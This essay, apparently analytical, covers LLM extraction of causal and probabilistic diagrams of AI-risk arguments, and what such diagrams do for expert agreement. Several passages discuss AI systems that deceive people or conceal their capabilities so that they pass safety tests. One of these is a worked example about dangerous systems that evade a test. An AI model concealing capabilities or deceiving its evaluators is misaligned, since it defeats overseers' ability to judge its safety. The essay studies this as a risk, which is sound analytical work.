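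Meyer used AMTAIR to turn the six-premise chain in Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 boxes and 29 arrows, with more than 100 probability questions. One box represents the decision to deploy AI systems that may be misaligned. Arrows point to it from the boxes for how strong the incentives to build such systems are and whether the AI deceives people.

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
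|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The box also gives a 70% overall probability of deployment. These figures are plausible, but none is among Carlsmith's six. Meyer says the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The published prompt includes an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities. It has places for the questions and the outline, but not for Carlsmith's text. Unless the user supplied the text separately, the model had only the outline and whatever it had learned in training.

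In a later example of policy analysis, Meyer attributes the 70% to Carlsmith, giving it as the probability in "Carlsmith's original model" that misaligned systems are deployed. Meyer supposes that compulsory safety certification would lower this to between 10% and 20%, and estimates that the risk of catastrophe would then fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. An official reading this would reasonably think that the forecast rests on Carlsmith's judgement.

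The top of the same network contains an arithmetic error. It gives human disempowerment an overall probability of 0.208, and existential catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. That implies a risk of 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the catastrophe box shows 5%. The figure 0.208 is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, and the language model seems to have assigned it to disempowerment by mistake. Disempowerment comes after five premises, when the product is 0.054, which would give the correct total.

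Even Meyer's small test case, a network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar problem. The output gives overall probabilities of 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, but the tables imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.453 for wet grass. Software could catch both errors by recalculating the probabilities from the tables.

### What Meyer tested

Meyer recruited Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, to test how consistently people extract such diagrams. They separately extracted diagrams by hand from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current AI might contribute to existential risk. Their main boxes and arrows were almost the same, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer mentions the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which reasonable readers might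 translate as anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Even when people do the extraction, therefore, the probabilities depend partly on the reader.

Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. Meyer reports that the software also found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's report, and that its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings. But Meyer gives no scores, such as the share of arrows that matched. The chapter's figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is the level at which Meyer thinks the software would become useful. Meyer leaves a full validation with five to ten experts for later. That would show whether the software's diagrams match the ones people draw from the same text, but someone would still have to ask Carlsmith whether the diagram of his report matches his beliefs.

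Meyer did not observe researchers, officials or funders using the diagrams to coordinate. Meyer mentions users who had "aha" moments, but does not say who they were or what they did next. In the *Conclusion*, Meyer says that the method works best on well-structured academic arguments and has trouble with informal discussion and political rhetoric, which is a serious limit for a tool meant to connect researchers with policymakers. Even perfect extraction would not resolve disagreements over values and acceptable risk, which Meyer concedes survive perfect communication.

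### How many of the author's arrows does a language model find?

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on a larger collection of text, 292 academic papers whose authors had drawn causal loop diagrams. They removed each diagram and any explicit references to it, then asked ten language models to reconstruct it from the remaining text. They told the models how many boxes to draw.

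Another language model graded the results. Precision measured how well the text or the original diagram supported the extracted arrows, and recall measured how much of the original diagram the extraction captured, with more weight on the important parts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model overall, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.535 out of 1. It scored 0.85 for the precision of its arrows but only 0.31 for their recall. The average diagram had about 37 arrows, so the model would have missed about 26 of them if all arrows counted equally.

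Some of the misses occurred because about 12% of the original boxes never appeared in the texts. But the models also did worse when the author implied a cause without stating it, as writers on AI risk often do. Precision was high, but Saklad and colleagues accepted an arrow if the text supported it, even if the original diagram did not include it.

Models score higher on easier tasks. GPT-4 scored above 85 out of 100 on clean examples from *NoisyCausal* (2026), a benchmark of texts with known causal diagrams, though smaller models did much worse when the examples contained distractions. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts with marked causes and effects, one small model's F1 score was 0.08 when its cause-and-effect pairs had to match the reference wording exactly, and 0.60 when a similar meaning was enough. Meyer's target of 70–80%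 could therefore be strict or lenient, depending on the scoring rule.

### What divides podcast guests on AI risk?

Conversations are harder than papers to turn into diagrams because speakers leave more unsaid. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent voices on AI. At each stage, two language models worked separately, and a third checked their answers against the source material and made the final decision.

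The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted the guest's conclusions and sorted the supporting premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. They also added unstated premises that the guest's argument needed. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe to keeping the most complex software ever made free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

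Koçak and colleagues obtained 1,943 conclusions this way, and 76% of them rested on at least one unstated premise. About a third of causal premises and more than 40% of evaluations were unstated. The output is closer to an argument map than to a causal diagram.

To find out where people disagreed, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. They then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, had three root disagreements:

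- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones and make a failure recoverable;
- whether past success in countering new technologies is relevant to a risk that allows no second chance.

In the debate on existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements but only 29% of premises. Forecasts made up 26% of root disagreements and 11% of premises, while facts made up 19% of root disagreements and 39% of premises. Evaluations made up only 11% of root disagreements. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up almost half of the root disagreements. Definitions and values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI and human relationships, but the sample was too small to be sure.

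These results support Meyer's idea that much of the dispute about existential risk concerns causes and likelihoods, which a diagram can represent. They are weaker evidence that values matter little. Koçak and colleagues argue that they did not mistake silence for agreement, because their models recovered unstated values. But if the models gave two guests the same conventional value because neither had mentioned one, the analysis would have missed any real conflict between their values.

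Two doctoral students checked the extraction by analysing thirty of the summaries themselves, then reviewing the arguments that the models had extracted from them. In the output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In the output from June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This is a good result, but the students worked from summaries written by language models, so they couldn't catch anything the summaries had distorted or left out.

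For the comparison of guests, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with each other. In the existential-risk debate, both of the first two models found 74% of the conflicts on the final list, and they traced 60% to exactly the same premises. The method is designed to work without the speakers' participation, and no guest checked whether the extracted arguments were accurate.

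### When the model supplies the beliefs

*Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models rely on the text they are given. The researchers gave models a list of possible causes and effects of hurricanes, along with social media posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The models had to extract a causal diagram of each hurricane, which the researchers compared with a diagram based on official reports. They then repeated the test with posts that contained no relevant information.

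A model relying only on the posts should have drawn nothing in the second test, but GPT-5.5 still drew diagrams. Its F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.58 for Irma and from 0.66 to 0.41 for Harvey. For Irma, all the arrows it drew without evidence were correct. Grok 4.3 drew a diagram for Irma but declined to draw one for Harvey.

An emergency planner might welcome a correct arrow wherever it came from, but in a diagram of someone's world model, even a true arrow is a mistake if that person doesn't believe it. Other researchers fill gaps deliberately. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) have language models infer the steps between a stated cause and its effect, then check the links against 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025)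 uses language models instead of experts to fill in a network's probability tables. Both methods can help someone who wants to know how the world works, but someone who wants to know what Carlsmith thinks needs the gaps to stay visible.

Language models' own answers about AI risk tend to be similar. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, prompted 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The models gave loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of their answers.

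Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect both their training data, including published surveys of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning them. The study used one English prompt and did not involve extracting anyone's argument, so it can't show how much this tendency affects diagrams. But it suggests one way automated extraction could make people seem to agree.

Suppose a sceptic thinks safeguards will fail with probability 0.2, and that a failure would lead to catastrophe with probability 0.05. A pessimist puts these at 0.6 and 0.5. If catastrophe requires a failure, the sceptic's risk is 1% and the pessimist's is 30%. Now suppose each writes down only the first number, and a language model fills in 0.1 for the second in both diagrams. The risks become 2% and 6%, so the disagreement shrinks from thirtyfold to threefold without either person changing their mind. Using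 several language models, as Koçak and colleagues did, would not prevent this if they all tended to fill in the same number for both people.

### Asking the author

The most direct safeguard is to have the author approve each arrow and number before anyone presents the diagram as the author's view. AMTAIR already lets experts correct the outline before the probabilities go in, but an expert can misread the argument in the same way as the software.

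Approving 29 arrows is manageable, but it won't reveal arrows the software missed, and the results of Saklad and colleagues suggest that missing arrows are the more common error. The 23 boxes in the Carlsmith network form 253 pairs. Only 29 pairs have an arrow, so the diagram implies that there is no direct effect between the boxes in the other 224. An interviewer could go through the 23 boxes and ask what else directly affects each one, instead of asking about every pair.

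Checking more than 100 probabilities would take longer. The interviewer could start with the ones that affect the conclusion most and leave the rest blank. The interviewer should ask for the author's number before showing the software's, since people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen.

Each arrow and number should also have a label showing whether the author stated it, the software inferred it from the text, or the software supplied it. Quotations would help justify these labels. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes software that extracts causal maps, including one from a newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and others, and can quote the text to justify its decisions. But a quotation can't directly confirm a premise that the author left unstated. For unstated premises, a developer could use Jeong and colleagues' test and run the extraction again without the text.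 Any arrow or number that still appears may have come from the model, so the author should check it first.

Some authors will be unavailable, and a government report may have dozens of authors who chose vague wording because they may have disagreed. In either case, the diagram's title should call it one reading of the document and name the person or software that made it.

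## Why would a shared diagram lead people to agree, and do they need one to act together?

People who propose shared diagrams expect that drawing one will make a group define its terms, split a large dispute into smaller ones, show which of those matters most, and give everyone a draft to correct. All four effects are plausible, but they depend on conditions that disputes about AI risk may not meet. People can also act together without any of these effects.

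### Common definitions and a common draft

People can only put a probability on a box if they can tell its states apart. Ana and Ben put the probability that safeguards fail under wide deployment at 0.2 and 0.6, but they may be using different definitions of "fail". Suppose Ben means that at least one user gets round the safeguards, while Ana means a breach that puts many people in danger. If Ben thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a failure by his definition is also one by hers, his probability for her event is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so they agree, and they can discover this without learning anything new about AI.

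Defining terms can also expose disagreement between people who endorse the same sentence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but someone who accepts both probably means something milder by "concerned" than someone who accepts only the first.

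A glossary could provide much of the same clarity about terms. But people notice vagueness sooner with a network, because they can't easily fill in the probabilities for a vague box.

Starting from a draft diagram also helps. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, writes that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to produce their own. A draft also lets critics object to an arrow in the diagram rather than to a colleague. But whoever draws the draft chooses its boxes, and people busy correcting them may not notice that one is missing.

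### Which part of a dispute matters most?

Suppose Eva and Dan are assessing an argument with three premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The numbers are invented.

| Premise | Eva | Dan | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build highly autonomous AI systems. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended. | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 23% |
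| People fail to stop them before a catastrophe. | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 77% |
| All three | 20% | 1% | 20 | 100% |

Eva's total is 20 times Dan's. Because the probabilities multiply, this ratio is the product of the ratios for the three premises, 1 × 2 × 10. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each premise accounts for a definite share of the gap. The third premise accounts for log 10 / log 20, or about 77%. Eva and Dan should probably discuss whether people could stop such systems, and they don't need to discuss the first premise, since they agree on it.

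In percentage points, the effect of each premise would depend on the order in which Dan adopts Eva's numbers. If he adopts her number for the third premise first, his total rises 9 points, from 1% to 10%. If he has already adopted her number for the second premise, the same change raises his total 18 points, from 2% to 20%. Both are tenfold increases, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale. However, the logarithmic method works only when the total is purely a product of the premises. If Dan also believed in a second route to catastrophe, he would add its probability to the product, and the shares would no longer sum neatly.

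The premise with the largest gap is not always the one most worth investigating, because there may be no way to get evidence about it. For choosing what to investigate, forecasters use value of information, a measure of how far learning the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast. Take someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and is considering two questions:

- A common event has a 50% chance of happening. The forecast would rise to 15% if it did and fall to 5% if it didn't, so the average shift is 5 points.
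- A rare event has a 2% chance of happening. The forecast would rise to 60% if it did and fall to about 9% if it didn't, so the average shift is about 2 points.

By this measure, the common event is the better one to study. Hickman instead uses mutual information, which compares the probabilities of the two events occurring together with what they would be if the events were unrelated. The rare event scores slightly higher on it, at 0.0225 bits against 0.0209, because it gives more weight to one large shift than to many small ones. People who agree on every number in a diagram can therefore still disagree about what to study first.

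Hickman and a collaborator, Rajashree Agrawal, tested this kind of scoring at a 2023 event. Half the participants wrote questions that would help to forecast something difficult, such as the share of the world's married couples in 2050 who will be same-sex. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts with them. On average, questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored as more informative than the ones people wrote. Hickman stresses that the tournament was very small. It also measured only how informative the questions were, not whether answering them brought people closer to agreement.

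### People who divide the world differently

The comparison between Eva and Dan works only if both accept the three premises as a sensible way to divide the question. Suppose Dan doesn't think that AI systems have goals in any useful sense. He regards them as software and worries about operators who trust them too much. If pressed for a number, he might offer 0.25 for the second premise, but he doesn't reason from that number, and evidence about the premise wouldn't change his mind. The 77% would then come from an answer he gave to be cooperative and wouldn't measure his disagreement with Eva. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers avoided this problem by leaving entries blank.

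Hickman calls the basic concepts people think with "primitives", and gives the example of Arjun and Bernice, who are considering two questions about how governments would cope with two different crises. Arjun applies a single concept, institutional competence, to both crises, so he finds the second question nearly redundant. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately and considers both questions essential.

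An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Arjun and Bernice both think the government has a 50% chance of mishandling each crisis. Bernice treats the two as independent, so she puts the probability that it mishandles both at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Arjun thinks that if the government mishandles one, it has a 90% chance of mishandling the other, so his figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. They would give the same answers to a questionnaire about each crisis separately, even though Arjun's probability of a double failure is almost twice Bernice's.

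Hickman suggests giving people separate trees and asking them to make forecasts on each other's. Eva would estimate how often operators trust AI too much, and Dan would estimate how often systems pursue unintended goals. They could then ask whether they differ about the answers, how much each answer matters, or how the answers are connected. This takes at least twice as much work as using one shared tree, and Dan may still find some of Eva's questions meaningless. But because he would have his own tree, Eva could learn what he believes as well as what he rejects.

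How often the simpler method will work depends on how much experts already agree about causal structure. Meyer expects them to differ less about structure than about probabilities. Hickman thinks that with emerging technologies they also disagree about the fundamental causal mechanisms. If Hickman is right, groups will often need to work through the causal structure before they fill in probabilities.

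### When rational people have to agree

Even people who accept the same diagram may put different numbers in it. A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) seems to offer hope that they could still agree. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities are equal. Prior probabilities are those a person holds before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

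Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

In a harder version, neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, so neither can tell how much evidence is behind the other's probability. One sees three heads and a tail, and the other sees three tails and a head, so their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. According to the theorem, they will reach the same probability if they keep exchanging revised probabilities, but they would get there at once if they compared their tosses. This is a good argument for recording the evidence behind each number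 in a diagram, as well as the number.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples, retold here as a card game, shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Eva and Dan estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Both know that Eva will learn whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and that Dan will learn only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Eva knows that it is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Dan knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. But Dan can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Eva wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1. Dan therefore can't be sure that Eva knows his number, so their numbers aren't common knowledge and can differ.

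Telling each other their probabilities fixes this. If Dan announces 1/3, Eva learns nothing new and repeats that she is at 1/2. But Dan now knows that the card can't be the 3, because then Eva would have used his announcement to rule out the 4 and moved to zero. He is left with 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2.

Real disputes seldom meet the theorem's conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2014) identifies four further assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each updates it by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which two people with the same prior go on disagreeing openly when any one of these assumptions is relaxed.

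The shared prior is the condition that matters most for AI risk. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when they have "innate" differences in priors. Enough coin tosses will usually overwhelm a difference in priors, but there are no past cases of permanent human disempowerment to count, so people rely much more on their priors. A diagram can show Eva and Dan that their priors differ, but Aumann's theorem then gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

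### How the same evidence can push people apart

New evidence about AI can push Eva and Dan further apart instead of gradually bringing them together. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people can agree on a Bayesian network and all its conditional probabilities, see the same evidence, reason correctly, and still change their beliefs in opposite directions. This can happen even if they differ only about a background box that affects what the evidence means.

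Suppose Eva and Dan both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The system then passes a safety test. They agree on how often different kinds of system pass:

- Safe systems pass 80% of the time.
- Dangerous systems that conceal what they can do pass 95% of the time.
- Other dangerous systems pass 10% of the time.

They disagree only about how many dangerous systems conceal. Dan thinks 10% do. His probability that a dangerous system would pass is

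P(pass | dangerous) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185

and his probability that this system is dangerous falls to

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.5 × 0.185) / (0.5 × 0.185 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 19%

Eva thinks 90% of dangerous systems conceal. She therefore expects a dangerous system to pass with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, which is more often than a safe one. When a system passes, her probability that it is dangerous rises to about 52%. The same result reassures Dan and slightly worries Eva, and neither has made a mistake. A pass should make people more worried if they think more than about 82% of dangerous systems conceal, and less worried if they think fewer do.

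If the system passes the test again, Dan and Eva disagree even more. Assuming the two results are independent for any given kind of system, Dan's estimate falls to about 13% and Eva's rises to about 56%. Evidence about concealment would do more to bring them into agreement. If it brought them both to 50% on that question, a single pass would leave both estimates at about 40%.

The shape of the network determines whether this can happen. Here, arrows run to "passes the test" from both "dangerous" and "conceals". If the only arrow came from "dangerous", Eva and Dan would have to agree on how often dangerous systems pass, and they would always move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues proved that, in small networks, people who agree on the tables can move in opposite directions only if some route leads from a starting box to the evidence without going through the hypothesis. When the researchers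 gave three such networks random probabilities, simulated pairs of people diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials.

Jern and colleagues also re-examined older experiments that psychologists had taken as evidence of irrationality. In one (Plous, 1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it is unsafe. Someone who thinks that breakdowns are inevitable and that good plants contain them can reasonably find the account reassuring, while someone who thinks a safe plant wouldn't break down can reasonably find it alarming. Jern and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since nobody recorded what the participants had assumed. Reports of contained AI incidents could easily divide people in the same way.

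To control the assumptions, Jern and colleagues ran an experiment with 417 people. Participants saw how common each of four invented diseases was, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, participants who reasoned correctly should have become more certain of their first judgement. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, becoming less certain was the most common response, at 40%. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account.

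*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication with 314 people that found a similar pattern. When correct reasoning called for more certainty, 44.8% of participants became more certain, compared with 30.5% of the control group. But the average size of the shift did not differ significantly between the two groups, and people moved apart less than ideal reasoners would have. A safety test may therefore divide real disputants less than the calculation for Eva and Dan implies.

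Jern and colleagues' account also can't show that a group is being rational if everyone can predict that it will grow more pessimistic whatever the news. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard account of rationality, people's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their future rational opinion, so they can't rationally predict which way it will move. Eva couldn't have predicted which way hers would move. Before the test, her possible answers averaged 50%, and her probability of danger would have dropped to about 40% if the system had failed.

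Eva may find it odd that a failed test would reassure her. It does so because, in the tables, safe systems fail 20% of the time and concealing ones only 5%. If she thinks a failure should alarm her, she ought to revise the tables, and she might never have noticed the problem without writing them down. A diagram can also direct the conversation to the source of a disagreement. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, fits Bayesian networks to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarisation. Eva and Dan are divided by their views on concealment. But they already shared a diagram and almost every number in it, and the test still divided them.

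### What AI experts disagree about

Field's survey offers some evidence about what people actually disagree about. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

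If beliefs come in clusters like these, the 77% in Eva and Dan's table may be misleading. Dan's belief that AI systems are tools might lower his numbers both for unintended goals and for people's failure to stop them. That one belief would then explain the whole gap, which the table divides between two premises. A network, unlike a premise chain, could include the belief as a box with arrows to both premises.

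Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with ideas that safety researchers take for granted. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The survey's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, the figure was 58%. If an interviewer asked these experts to fill in a box labelled "instrumental convergence", most would have to form an opinion on the spot, and it would appear in the diagram as a belief they already held.

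Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Among survey respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

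The survey included a small test of whether explanation changes minds. Respondents read one of four short passages, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI for comparison, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely moved, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weak substitute for learning a field. Still, the result does not support the idea that defining the terms is enough to change people's views.

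### Acting together for different reasons

People may not need a shared diagram to act together. Ana and the critic who added an arrow to her diagram could both support compulsory incident reports while disagreeing about what makes AI dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. His lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea from law to democratic discussion.

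Sunstein's negotiators stop as soon as they have enough in common to decide the case. A diagram's designer wants Ana and her critic to do nearly the opposite and work back from the policy to their beliefs about causes.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements for AI policy. They think the approach works best when action is urgent and the parties are far from agreeing on the underlying questions. They acknowledge that their recommendation depends on judging AI issues to be urgent and the debates behind them to be intractable. Someone who expects the debates to be settled soon, or who sees no hurry, has less reason to accept the recommendation.

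A diagram could still be useful to people who never agree on what it means. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object, an artefact that groups with different purposes can all use without agreeing on its full meaning. They had studied the early twentieth-century work of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, whose scientists depended on amateur collectors and trappers who did not share their interest in evolutionary theory. Both groups used maps with the same outline of California, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites while the scientists' showed ecological zones. Standard forms for recording specimens let the collectors and trappers gather data that the scientists could use.

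A causal diagram might work as a boundary object, like the outline of California. Researchers who study group modelling have suggested this about diagrams that participants draw together. A researcher could use the diagram to look for open questions, a funder to find neglected areas, and an official to find where a rule could interrupt a dangerous sequence. They wouldn't need to agree on the probabilities. But a boundary object has to be loose enough for each group to adapt, whereas a Bayesian network needs exact definitions and a number in every row of its tables. Filling in those tables lets a group calculate probabilities, but the group may lose people who were willing to agree only to the outline.

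Being explicit about probabilities could also harden a dispute. Ana and her critic can support the same rule without telling each other that their main worries are misplaced. Once their numbers are public, each has a position to defend and can see that the other's favourite safeguard does little in her own model. They might also start to treat agreement on the numbers as a precondition for a rule they both already wanted. This risk is plausible, but it would take evidence to know how often it outweighs the benefits.

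### When someone has to apply the measure

The main objection to Sunstein's approach is that an agreement nobody has examined can fail just when people need it. Stix and Maas concede that a practical agreement may suddenly break down over a later question. They also warn that loose wording can make parties appear to agree on a policy when they don't, and that the result may be another set of broad principles with little effect.

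How serious this is depends on what the parties have agreed to. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. The May 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" is an abstract formula, which people could sign without agreeing on what anyone should do about the risk. A rule that companies must report incidents is more particular, but its supporters can still want different reports. Ana wants reports of failed safeguards, while her critic wants reports of people misusing systems that work as intended. If the reporting form covers only failures, the critic has supported a rule that won't produce the reports she wants. They could prevent this without a diagram by telling each other their reasons.

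Other measures are more fragile because they require people to judge the danger later. Suppose Eva and Dan both support a rule that a company may release an AI system if it has passed a safety test and the probability that it is dangerous is below 25%. A system passes the test, but Dan puts the probability at 19% and wants to allow the release, while Eva puts it at 52% and wants to block it. Each may suspect the other of bad faith, because they agreed to the same rule and saw the same test result.

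Someone could have discovered the problem before they signed by asking each of them separately what they would want to happen if a system passed. This doesn't require a diagram, and it is in the spirit of Sunstein's advice to move from abstractions to particular cases. Once they know that their answers differ, they can use the network to find out why and to write a better rule. With their shared tables, a pass brings the probability of danger below 25% only for someone who thinks that fewer than about 20% of dangerous systems conceal. Eva and Dan could agree that a pass will count only if separate evidence puts concealment below that level. They would still disagree about how common concealment is, but they would have agreed in advance on what evidence would decide the matter.

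## Do people reason better with a causal or probabilistic diagram in front of them?

Someone had to combine several conditional probabilities to show Eva and Dan that a passed safety test would divide them, and few people can do that reliably in their heads. In experiments, people solved such problems better when they built a Bayesian network in software that did the calculations. Results are more mixed for causal diagrams that people only look at. These helped people make decisions about an unfamiliar matter, but people often made worse decisions about familiar matters with a diagram than without one.

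### Teams that built Bayesian networks

The closest test of a shared probabilistic diagram comes from IARPA, the research body of the US intelligence agencies. It funded four university teams to develop software that would help analysts reason about evidence together. One team produced BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), which combines Bayesian networks with a Delphi process, short online courses and help with writing reports (Nicholson and Korb, 2020). Users choose the boxes, add arrows, enter probabilities and check how the network responds to evidence. At each step they have to finish their own version before they can see anyone else's, so the first confident draft doesn't shape all the others. They can then discuss the versions and revise their own, and a facilitator can merge them into a group version.

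Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested BARD on 256 adults. They randomly assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, the participants wrote reports on three problems, two of which contained traps that often mislead people.

The Kernel Error problem involves explaining away, in which learning that one cause was present makes another less likely. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have a 30% chance of wetting a lawn overnight, independently, and nothing else can wet it. If the lawn is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59%. Someone who then learns that it rained should lower that probability back to 30%, but people have trouble making this adjustment.

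The Cyberattack problem involves dependent evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a warning is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One warning should raise the probability to 80%, and a second, independent warning should raise it to 94%. If the second warning only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 80%.

Markers gave points for correct answers and for the observations that a sound justification should contain.

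| Problem | Points available | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | 34 | 6.9 | 18.3 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | 38 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, so these are very large effects. Korb and colleagues disguised 30 reports as the other group's work to check whether the markers recognised BARD reports by their layout and favoured them. They found no effect on the scores.

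### What produced the improvement?

Some of the gain could have come from teamwork alone. Each BARD team had about five active members, and the facilitator was free to submit the best member's report. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five independent reports would score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average individual's. Choosing the best report could therefore account for much of the advantage, but only if teams could tell which one it was. Korb and colleagues did not test teams that used ordinary documents, but thought it highly unlikely that such teams would have beaten BARD on these problems.

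*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) also found a benefit when people worked alone. In a laboratory, 29 people used a version of BARD without group features and 30 used blank Word documents. The three problems included Kernel Error and Cyberattack. The BARD users earned 48% of the available points and the Word users 32%, an effect size of 0.85. On the questions that the problems explicitly asked, leaving out points for background and justification, the scores were 48% and 20%, an effect size of 1.62.

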